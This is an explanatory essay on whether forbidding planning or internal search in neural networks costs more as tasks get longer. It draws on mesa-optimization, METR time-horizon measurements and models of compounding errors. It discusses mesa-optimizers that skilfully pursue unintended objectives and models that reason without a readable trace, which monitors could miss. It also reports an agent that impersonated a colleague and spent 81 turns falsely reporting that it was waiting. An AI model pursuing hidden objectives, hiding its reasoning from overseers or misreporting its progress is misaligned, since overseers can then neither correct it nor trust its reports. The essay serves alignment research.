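# Does the Cost of Forgoing Planning in AI Grow with the Length of the Task?

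## What does it mean to forbid planning, and how is the length of a task measured?

In artificial intelligence, planning means generating possible courses of action, working out where each would lead, and choosing one by some standard. Chess programs do this openly, in code that programmers wrote. A neural network gets its behaviour from numbers that training adjusts rather than from written rules, but it might also learn to plan, and that planning would be hidden. Some AI safety researchers think this is dangerous and have considered building networks that cannot plan. The obvious objection is that such networks would be less capable. One version of this objection holds that the loss is small for short tasks and grows as AI moves to long ones that it carries out alone. Judging that claim requires knowing exactly what the network would lose and what makes a task long.

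### Search and heuristics

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Here, internal search means computation inside a network that generates possible actions or plans, evaluates them against an objective and picks among them. The alternative is a network of learned heuristics, which are responses that training fixes in advance and that the network applies without comparing options when it runs. These two mechanisms may produce the same behaviour. In the paper's example, a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well but is not an optimizer, because a human designer did the searching beforehand.

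Tic-tac-toe can be played perfectly without search by following a few simple rules, such as completing a line if you can and otherwise blocking your opponent's. A network that has learned these rules never has to work out what the opponent would do next. Chess has far too many positions for a short list of rules to give perfect play. When Hubinger and colleagues wrote, the best chess, Go and shogi programs combined learned heuristics with hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search, which explores sample continuations from the current position and favours the moves that turn out well. They thought it plausible that a plain network trained to play chess well would have to learn something like tree search, but they offered no experiment to support this.

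Training is a kind of search in which a learning algorithm adjusts a network's parameters and keeps the changes that improve its score on a training objective. If the resulting network also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is Greek for "below", in contrast to *meta*). The developers chose the training objective, but the network's own search follows whatever internal objective happened to produce good scores. For example, an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red may have acquired the objective of reaching doors or that of reaching red things, and its training record would look the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to the wrong place. This is worse than ordinary incompetence because the agent is still skilled but uses that skill to pursue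 an objective nobody intended.

The inner alignment problem is the problem of making a network's internal objective match the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that developers might not need to solve it if they could prevent mesa-optimizers from arising at all. This is the argument for denying networks search, because without a search there is no internal objective for it to serve. They suggest measures that might help, such as training on narrow tasks, penalizing the time a network spends computing, and placing the search in ordinary code outside the learned part. They are tentative about this reasoning, and concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective. If they are right to hesitate, a ban on search could reduce a network's performance and still leave it with an objective that doesn't match the training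 objective.

### Three different bans

"No planning" can refer to bans of very different severity, and arguments about the cost often slide from one to another.

The ban on *internal search* applies only to what happens inside the network, so the model may still reason in writing. Language models commonly write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model under this ban would use heuristics to produce each word, but it could still list several ways to repair a program, note the drawbacks of each and choose one, as long as it did so in text that developers can read.

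A ban on *deliberation* goes further by requiring the model to respond at once, without weighing alternatives either in writing or internally. Software around the model may still call it many times and compare the answers. A chess program with hard-coded tree search can be built this way, with the network quickly evaluating each position and ordinary code looking ahead.

A ban on *planning anywhere in the system* also rules out that code and any program that drafts a plan and assigns its steps. This leaves only reflexes that respond to the current situation.

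These bans could reduce performance by very different amounts, so a measurement made under one ban does not carry over to another. A system that loses only its internal search might recover most of its ability by writing more, but a system forbidden to plan anywhere cannot recover this way.

Experiments rarely impose any of the three exactly. Nobody has shown that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) lacks internal search. Hubinger and colleagues explain that this is hard to show because researchers have only a limited view into networks and no general, precise definition of "optimizer" to test against. Instead, researchers commonly stop a language model from writing out its reasoning and see how much it can still do. Ward, Gould and Woodruff ran tests of this kind in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They worry about models that reason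 at length without leaving a written trace, because developers and monitoring systems could not easily catch dangerous planning in such models. Their test removes the chain of thought and leaves the network's internal computation alone, which is the reverse of what a ban on internal search would do. The test is closer to a ban on deliberation, but milder, since the network can still search internally if it has learned how.

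### How METR measures the length of a task

The usual measure for long tasks is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) introduced in 2025. It measures a task by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, built the measure in four steps.

They began by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. The suite held 170 tasks. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs much faster on graphics chips takes eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful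 attempts, an average that limits the effect of a single very slow person. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings. They did not count failed attempts, which arguably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) later adjusted for human failure rates where it had the data.

Next, each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure. They then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running between 0 and 1, to the success rates against the logarithm of human time:

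$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task and *p(t)* is the model's predicted chance of success. The fit gives each model its own *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from ten minutes to twenty lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from five hours to ten.

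The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. METR (2026), in a March note on the modelling assumptions behind the measure, writes the horizon at success rate *p* as

$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an 80% success rate, the bracket equals one quarter. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A fivefold gap implies a *β* of about 0.86. With that *β*, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon would complete 80% of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and just under a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

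The time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an AI can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon, rather than all being about 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it.

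Estimates of a single model's time horizon have wide error bars. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to more than twenty. The trend is steadier than the individual values. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. In the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,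 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Comparing a restricted system with an unrestricted one on the same tasks is somewhat safer than quoting either horizon alone, because the two measurements share some of the error.

### Long tasks, many actions, deep lookahead

METR requires a long task to take a human a long time and to be a coherent unit of work that does not split trivially into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems therefore counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Searching ten million words of text for one fact is not a long task either, since many readers could each take a part. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

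The rule affects how much is lost by forbidding planning. A company whose 1,000 hours of work can be split into one-hour tasks needs only a system that can handle one-hour tasks, so a penalty that grows with task length would barely affect it. But the word "trivially" leaves much unclear, because some projects can be split only after careful thought about how to divide them, and that thought may itself be planning.

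A task's length in human time also differs from the number of actions it takes. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the METR researcher David Rein suggests the number of actions as one intuition for what the time horizon measures, but adds that it is hard to pin down. He describes one of METR's hardest tasks, finding two inputs that produce the same output in a modified version of an old hashing algorithm, as requiring expertise more than a long series of actions. The number of actions also depends on who does the task, since AI agents often write code in one go that a human would build up in stages.

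Logs of real runs are also a poor guide to task length. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where some code was stored. It renamed its own account after the colleague, sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting. Only two of the run's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. Repeated failures, they note, can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80, so a long log may reflect mistakes rather than a demanding task.

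Lookahead depth, another separate quantity, is the number of steps ahead a system must evaluate consequences to choose well now. Wang and colleagues mention a test in which models run a simulated vending business. The runs exceed 20 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), yet the decisions are simple. By contrast, a single chess move may take a person five minutes and depend on a position eight moves later. The argument that a ban on planning hurts more on long tasks depends on lookahead depth, because search is useful when a good choice now depends on distant consequences. The time horizon does not measure lookahead depth, so anyone who uses it in this argument has to show that longer tasks need deeper lookahead, or that length makes search valuable for some other reason.

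### Three units for the penalty

The capability penalty is what a restricted system loses against an unrestricted one. It can be a loss in success rate, in percentage points on tasks of a given length, or a loss in time horizon. It can also be a delay: the months until restricted systems reach the point where unrestricted ones stand today. If both kinds of system improve at the same pace, the delay follows from the horizons,

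$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2\frac{h_{\text{unrestricted}}}{h_{\text{restricted}}}$$

where *D* is the doubling time.

Whether the penalty grows can depend on the unit used to measure it. Suppose a ban cuts the horizon of the two-hour model above to one hour and leaves the slope of its curve unchanged. METR's March note gives some support for a common slope, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each model did, but a ban on planning might change the slope. Under these assumptions, the ban lowers the success rate by about one percentage point on one-minute tasks, 14 on two-hour tasks and 9 on eight-hour tasks. The loss is smaller at eight hours because the unrestricted system also fails most of those tasks. The penalty therefore appears to grow if the tests stop at two hours and to shrink if they start there. As a ratio of horizons, the penalty is always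 a factor of two. As a delay, it is seven months if horizons double every seven months, and four months if they double every four. In hours, the gap is one hour now and 50 hours once the unrestricted horizon reaches 100 hours.

No unit of measurement is the natural choice. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, one on which each additional unit represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. METR's January note similarly says that doubling its horizon measure does not double the share of work that AI can take over, and that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. For such tasks, a penalty in the 50% horizon is a poor guide to what a buyer would lose.

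The curve fitting can also mislead. For the March note, METR changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from twelve hours to nine, because the fitted curve became steeper. A ban on planning that made a model fail more easy tasks could therefore lengthen its measured horizon, so an experiment on how much forbidding planning hurts performance should report success rates at each task length along with the horizon.

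## Why would the penalty grow with task length?

There are two separate arguments that the penalty for banning planning grows with task length. The first is that a network may meet too many different situations for training to prepare it for each, so it has to work out some of its actions when it runs. The second is that if a ban makes every step slightly less reliable, the damage accumulates over a long task. The arguments rest on different assumptions and imply different relationships between the penalty and task length.

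### Spreading training over many situations

The variety argument comes from a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Ten bits narrow about a thousand possible policies (rules for choosing actions) down to one, and 20 bits do the same for about a million. They hypothesize that any given level of performance takes a minimum number of bits. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the network's heuristics, or the network can supply them at run time by searching.

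Suppose a network may face *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training supplies *P* bits in total. A network that can search adds *x* bits of its own in whatever situation it meets, but building that ability uses up *f(x)* bits of training. The remaining training goes into heuristics, which have to cover all *N* situations, so each situation receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

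The *x* is not divided by *N* because the network only has to search in the situation it is in. Without search, each situation receives *P/N*. The loss from banning search is *x − f(x)/N*, which is positive once *N* exceeds *f(x)/x*.

Take *P* = 1,000, *x* = 20 and *f(20)* = 400 as an illustration:

| Situations (*N*) | Bits each, without search | Bits each, with search | Loss from a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
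| 10 | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 20.06 | 19.96 |

Banning search helps with ten situations, because the training that would have gone into search does more good when it goes into heuristics. As *N* grows, the loss levels off near 20 bits, since search never supplies more information than that. The relative loss keeps growing, so to match the searching network, a network of pure heuristics would need 2.6 times as much training for 100 situations and about 200 times as much for 10,000.

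How much the missing bits matter depends on how many bits the task requires. If 15 bits per situation are enough, heuristics alone provide enough for up to 66 situations but not for more, while the searching network always has enough. A developer who slowly widened the range of tasks would see no penalty at first, and then a large one.

The table fixes *x* at 20, but Hubinger and colleagues let training settle on whichever *x* gives the largest total. If *f(x)* is *x²*, which agrees with the figures above, the best *x* is half of *N* until *x* reaches about 32 bits, where search uses up the whole training budget. The loss from a ban is then 2.5 bits with ten situations and 10 bits with 40, and it levels off near 32 bits, so in this version the ban never helps. Hubinger and colleagues also note that limited computing power at run time puts a ceiling on *x*, which would also cap the loss.

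Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues say that their model "makes many questionable simplifying assumptions". One is that the effort needed to build a search doesn't depend on *N*. When they posted the argument on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter called this plainly false. Many problems that are very hard in general become easy when they have some special structure, but a search can exploit that structure only if training has built in knowledge of it. The reply was that the effort does vary with the environment, but less than the amount of optimization a task needs. If the effort rose in proportion to *N*, the term *f(x)/N* would never shrink, and the loss from a ban would not grow with variety.

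### From variety to length

The formula has no term for task length. To conclude that the penalty grows with length, one must also assume that longer tasks bring more situations that call for different policies.

The penalty could grow with task length because possibilities branch. If each step of a task can turn out in three ways, there are 729 possible histories after six steps, about 59,000 after ten and 3.5 billion after 20. If every history needed its own policy, the training budget in the example would leave heuristics with 1.4 bits per history after six steps and less than half a bit after seven. A search only has to deal with the branch that occurs. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this is why search is so useful in chess, Go and shogi, which they describe as "diverse, branching" environments.

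With branching this fast, however, the loss in the example has already reached 19.8 of its maximum 20 bits by the seventh step. Fast branching alone therefore can't explain why the penalty would keep rising between one-hour and one-week tasks. That would need a further reason, such as longer tasks requiring more bits in each situation.

The argument against the penalty growing with task length is that most histories don't need their own policy. An agent updating a thousand files for a new version of a software library can reach file 600 in many ways, but the same few rules work whatever happened before. *N* is the number of policies a network needs, so it stops rising early when the work consists of repeated subtasks. The simulated vending business, which involves simple decisions over 20 million tokens, may well be this kind of work. A varied task also doesn't necessarily require deep lookahead,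 since it can bring many new situations that each need only one step of foresight.

Variety doesn't require length either. Questions to a chatbot may take a person a minute each and still cover every subject. Training has to prepare a network for everything it will be asked to do, so *N* is enormous for a general-purpose model, even if all its tasks are short. In the toy model, such a network would lose nearly the full 20 bits under a ban, even on short tasks. This conflicts with half of the claim under examination, that the loss on short tasks is small. A network trained for one long but narrow job might lose much less.

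Hubinger and colleagues do connect length with search in a separate argument about compression. A network trained to output the path through one particular maze could memorise the list of turns or use a general procedure for finding paths. The list gets longer as the maze does, while the procedure stays the same size. If training favours networks with short descriptions, it may therefore produce a path-finding search once the maze is long enough, even if the network only ever sees that one maze. The argument assumes that the path has no simpler pattern, such as alternating left and right turns throughout.

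Situations also become less novel with experience. A commenter on the forum version described watching a child play logic puzzles. The child began each new game by trial and error, recognized solutions earlier and earlier, and went back to trial and error when the puzzles changed in kind. If networks are similar, the penalty would depend on how often a task presents unfamiliar kinds of problems, and a long task made up of familiar ones would need little search.

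### Would training produce a search at all?

A ban on internal search carries no penalty if networks don't search anyway. Vendrov (2022) argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that they mostly don't search. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error.

Vendrov disputes the compression argument. The shortest program for a job often is a search, but short programs can be very slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, is probably close to the shortest sorting program. Gradient descent looks for the best approximate answer within a fixed computing budget, not for the shortest program. Vendrov's example of such a budget is 50 consecutive steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each. A search uses some of that budget on candidates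 it then discards, and that computation could have gone to better heuristics instead.

Hubinger and colleagues had already made some of the same points, and they suggested penalizing computing time for similar reasons. They also noted that training improves a network through small changes and that a search algorithm may be useless until much of it is in place, so training might never produce one even where search would perform very well.

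Vendrov allows that gradient descent may well produce a search in settings with few regularities for heuristics to exploit, such as randomized mazes. His argument also leaves out control, in which a system such as a thermostat compares the actual temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference without considering alternatives. A network of many such controllers could still pursue goals without searching.

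The main reply came from John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*. He agrees that listing candidates and testing each one is wasteful, but he thinks an efficient search would do little of that. Some heuristics help with a wide range of goals, so each one learned in training gets a lot of use. Search can also be applied recursively to its own subproblems. After someone planning a wedding picks a venue, seating the guests there is a smaller problem of the same general kind. A network that learned one good routine for solving problems could use it repeatedly within a single task.

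Vendrov and Wentworth disagree partly because they define "search" differently. Vendrov defines it as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. Wentworth includes anything that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. People working on a hard problem spend most of their time on analogies and subproblems and may weigh only a few dozen complete options. Vendrov calls this "not very search-like", while Wentworth regards it as search at its most advanced. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) concluded that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

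The performance penalty from a ban depends on this definition. If the ban covers only the testing of many candidates, the penalty may be small at every task length, since by Vendrov's argument gradient descent rarely produces such a process. But this narrow ban would also leave general problem-solving in place, along with much of the danger. A ban on everything Wentworth calls search would remove more of the danger, but it is hard to see how a system could then handle a long, unfamiliar task.

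Experiments have since ruled out the strongest form of the objection, that gradient descent never produces anything like planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts the finding that the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents good moves up to three ply (single moves by either player) ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended that work to longer sequences and to alternative moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, and encodes the box moves it is going to make in its internal states. But Sokoban is very close to the randomized mazes that Vendrov had set aside. We can infer little from these results about programming or office work, where there may be far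 more regularities to exploit.

Commenters on the forum also disagreed about how far heuristics can go without search. One argued that a large enough set of heuristics could reach any level of performance. Another replied with a game in which two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string. After each turn, a standard function called SHA-256 scrambles the string so that it has no usable pattern, and after ten turns the first bit of the result decides the winner. A computer can instantly search all 1,024 possible sequences of moves, but no heuristic seems to help. The first commenter then limited the claim to "realistic" tasks but admitted that they couldn't define the term. Without a definition, nobody can say in advance which long tasks a network of heuristics would handle.

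### How small errors add up

The argument from errors assumes only that a ban on planning makes each step a little less reliable, regardless of what training produces or how varied the work is. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives a recent version of the argument, in which even a small error rate compounds over steps that depend on each other, so an agent that is reliable on short tasks nearly always fails on long ones.

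In its simplest form, a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is *pⁿ*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to work out the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Imagine an unrestricted agent that gets 99.9% of steps right and a restricted one that gets 99.8% right:

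| Steps | Unrestricted | Restricted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 81.9% | 8.6 |
| 693 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 23.3 |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 0.7 |

On ten-step tasks, a buyer would hardly notice the difference between the two agents. The gap in their success rates widens until the unrestricted agent succeeds half the time, then narrows as both come to fail almost always. The unrestricted agent reaches a 50% success rate at about 693 steps and the restricted agent at about 346. At any other success rate, the unrestricted agent's tasks are also twice as long.

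This is the simplest way to get a penalty that grows with length, but it isn't specific to planning. A slightly smaller network or slightly worse training data would produce the same table. For the ratio to grow, the ban would have to multiply the error rate per step by more in long tasks than in short ones, for example by two in one-hour tasks and by four in one-day tasks. That could happen if long tasks bring more unfamiliar situations, which is the premise the variety argument was missing.

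METR's data make it possible to compare this picture with real agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that its chance of failing in the next minute of work is always the same if it hasn't failed yet. The minutes are those a human would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon *h* is the half-life:

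$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord found that this pattern fits the data about as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25.

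Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole. The subtasks can be of any length, since in this model six ten-minute subtasks are exactly as risky as one 60-minute task. He took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that agents in early 2025 were poor at recovering from their mistakes. Humans did better than a constant hazard predicts. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. People might do better because they notice and repair their errors. Ord points out that the result might also come from averaging over people of different ability, since the stronger ones account for most of the successes on long tasks.

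### When the error rate changes along the way

Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. In a note titled *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he turned to the Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter *k*:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here *s* sets the time scale. A *k* of 1 gives a constant hazard, a lower *k* means the hazard falls as the task goes on, and a higher *k* means it rises. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents, with little change from older to newer models, and 0.37 for humans.

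Suppose a ban doubles the hazard at every point in a task. This squares the success rate whatever *k* is, so the gap still peaks at 25 percentage points. But the ratio of horizons is 2^(1/*k*), which is 3.2 when *k* is 0.6, 2 when the hazard is constant, and 1.4 when *k* is 2. Doubling the hazard therefore shortens the horizon more if agents become less likely to fail at each step as they go. The ratio doesn't grow with the length of the task in any of these cases.

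The right shape is harder to identify than those estimates suggest. A success curve across many tasks reflects both how the hazard changes within a task and how tasks differ. If some tasks are much easier than others of the same length, most successes on long tasks will come from the easy ones, and the hazard will seem to fall even if it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. METR's curve is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within tasks whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which meets this condition.

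Running the same agent on the same task several times gives more information. If the runs nearly always agree, some tasks are easy for the agent and others hopeless, and these differences explain much of the curve's gentle slope. The hazard within each task must then rise more steeply than the curve suggests. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found signs of a rising hazard in all five frontier models he tested from the older release. In the newer release, he found them in three of five models when comparing runs from different batches. The result is fragile, because when he used only tasks that humans had timed, it held for three of the five older models and none of ten newer ones.

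It also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The language model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and asked for the second half as a new task, its error rate fell back to that of a short task.

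If errors become more frequent as a task goes on, long tasks are harder than a constant error rate would predict. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested language models on puzzles that require keeping exact track of a changing state. Accuracy was 78% after ten steps, 34% after 30 and under 10% after 50. With a constant error rate, 78% at ten steps would mean 47% at 30 and 29% at 50. The paper attributes the steeper decline to an error rate that rises linearly with the number of steps. The experiment didn't compare a network that can search with one that can't, so a rising error rate might hurt both equally. It would increase the penalty for forgoing planning if search is what keeps an agent on course late in a task.

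Recovery works in the other direction. If an agent can repair its mistakes, a single error need not ruin the task, and *pⁿ* underestimates the chance of success. Wang and colleagues describe this with three states: the work is sound, it contains an error that can still be fixed, or it has failed for good. In their illustration, sound work picks up an error with probability 0.03, and an error turns into failure with probability 0.05. Suppose these probabilities apply at each step to two agents that differ only in how often they repair an existing error. The unrestricted agent does so with probability 0.5 per step, and the restricted agent with probability 0.2. After ten steps, the unrestricted agent has avoided failure in about 98% of runs and the restricted agent in about 96.5%. After 200 steps, the figures are about 60% and 34%.

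Actual agents are not very good at repairing their mistakes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the mistake. After a wrong step, the next was also roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Some of that increase may reflect hard tasks, where any step is likely to go wrong, but the errors are still far from independent, contrary to what the simple formula assumes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful but unconfirmed baseline. It describes actual outcomes as bimodal, with runs that either go fine or fail completely.

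How much harm a ban on planning would do depends partly on how agents recover from mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that the mistakes that start a failure are mostly errors of reasoning and planning, while invalid actions, though more common, are usually consequences of an earlier error. This suggests that worse planning would do more harm than an equal number of slips in execution. Yet the software agents often recovered from mistakes they hadn't noticed themselves, because error messages and other feedback revealed them. A learned habit of responding to error messages might be enough there, without search. The computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck, because they had less feedback to work with. If search helps an agent find its own way out of such a position, a ban would do more harm in tasks that give little feedback, and the harm would grow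 with every further step at which something could go wrong.

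## Does a longer task need deeper lookahead?

A hiker may need two weeks to follow a 300-kilometre trail with painted markers. At each fork, the hiker looks for the next marker and takes that path. The correct turn on the first day doesn't depend on anything that will happen on the tenth. The lookahead depth is one step, and it would be the same if the trail were ten times as long.

In one simple game, two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A game lasts about a minute. The first player can force a win by taking one counter, but taking two or three loses against a perfect opponent. To discover this by search, a player would need to look ahead to the end of the game, eleven moves in all. But a player who knows the rule "always leave a multiple of four" needs no lookahead.

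A long task can therefore require shallower lookahead than a short one, and a good rule can make deep lookahead unnecessary. METR's time horizons can't show whether longer tasks usually require deeper lookahead or whether learned rules can replace it, so answering these questions requires other evidence.

### Games that need one step of lookahead

Some of that evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) wanted to explain why standard algorithms master some games and fail at others. They collected 155 environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a set of computer-generated games, and 33 small grid worlds. None involved chance, and episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. The researchers listed every reachable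 state in each environment, so they could calculate the best action exactly.

Their measure of difficulty is based on a simple algorithm. At each step, it tries every possible sequence of the next *k* actions. After each sequence, it plays at random until the episode ends, repeats this *m* times, and averages the rewards. It then chooses the first action of the sequence with the best average. If *A* actions are available at every step, the effective horizon is

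$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

where *m<sub>k</sub>* is the smallest number of random runs that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With three actions, one step of lookahead and nine random runs, for example, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3. In an episode of *T* steps, the algorithm needs *T*²*A<sup>H</sup>* steps of experience in total. The cost therefore grows exponentially with *H*, but only with the square of the episode's length.

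In 104 of the 155 environments, one step of lookahead was enough, meaning that the action with the best average result under random play was always optimal. Nearly all the environments needed only a very small *k*. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 environments and in only 15 of the other 51. To explain why a single step can achieve so much, Laidlaw and colleagues cite Bertsekas's explanation that applying one step of lookahead to a rough estimate of each position's value is equivalent to a step of Newton's method, a procedure for solving equations that often converges very quickly.

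One step of lookahead still takes distant rewards into account, because the random runs continue to the end of the episode. The algorithm just doesn't choose carefully among the later actions. However, even when one step is enough in principle, it can require too many runs to be useful in practice. Suppose a game lasts ten steps with two actions at each, and only one of the 1,024 possible sequences earns a reward. After the right first action, random play finds the reward once in 512 attempts on average. After the wrong one, it never does. One step of lookahead can identify the right action, but only with hundreds of runs, and the effective horizon is about ten, the full length of the game.

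If every correct action earns a point instead, the effective horizon barely grows with the length of the game. This holds even if the player receives all the points at the end, because random play after a good action still scores better on average than random play after a bad one. The Atari game Freeway is between these two cases, with an effective horizon of at most 10.2 over its first 50 steps. The worst-case formula for a game of that length gives about 10<sup>25</sup> steps of experience, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million. The depth of lookahead a task needs depends on how much ordinary play reveals about the value of each choice, which has little to do with the task's length.

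Good habits also reduce the need to compare long sequences of actions, because a system that has them can judge an action by what usually follows it. Laidlaw and colleagues repeated their analysis in 82 environments, replacing the random runs after the first few actions with runs by a network already trained on human play or a similar game. The effective horizon accurately predicted how much this training changed the speed of learning.

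These results are about learning, though, and a ban on internal search applies to the trained network. An environment without chance also lets a network memorize a fixed list of actions, which would be useless for most office work. And 200 steps is not long. Laidlaw and colleagues couldn't calculate the effective horizon of full-length Atari games, but they ran their simple algorithm on seven of them. It beat both of the standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, in two games, and at least one of the two in three more. This suggests that crude lookahead remains useful in longer games, but Atari games usually have a running score, which many long jobs lack.

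### Correcting course instead of looking far ahead

Engineers often control machines by planning a few steps ahead, carrying out the first step and then planning again, a method called receding-horizon control. In many systems, the loss from using a limited planning window shrinks exponentially as the window gets longer.

Imagine a drone that has to stay above a line on the ground. Its distance from the line at step *t* is *x<sub>t</sub>*, its correction is *u<sub>t</sub>* and the push from the wind is *w<sub>t</sub>*:

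$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$$

Each step costs *x<sub>t</sub>*² + *u<sub>t</sub>*², so the drone pays for being off the line and for large corrections. The gusts are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of one, and a sensor reveals the next *k* of them. The best correction is then

$$u_t = -0.618\left(x_t + \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} 0.382^{\,i}\, w_{t+i}\right)$$

A gust five steps later than the next one gets less than 1% of its weight. Seeing further ahead therefore soon stops being useful:

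| Gusts known in advance | Average cost per step | Excess over full foresight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.618 | 1.171 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.171 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.451 | 0.004 |
| All | 0.447 | 0 |

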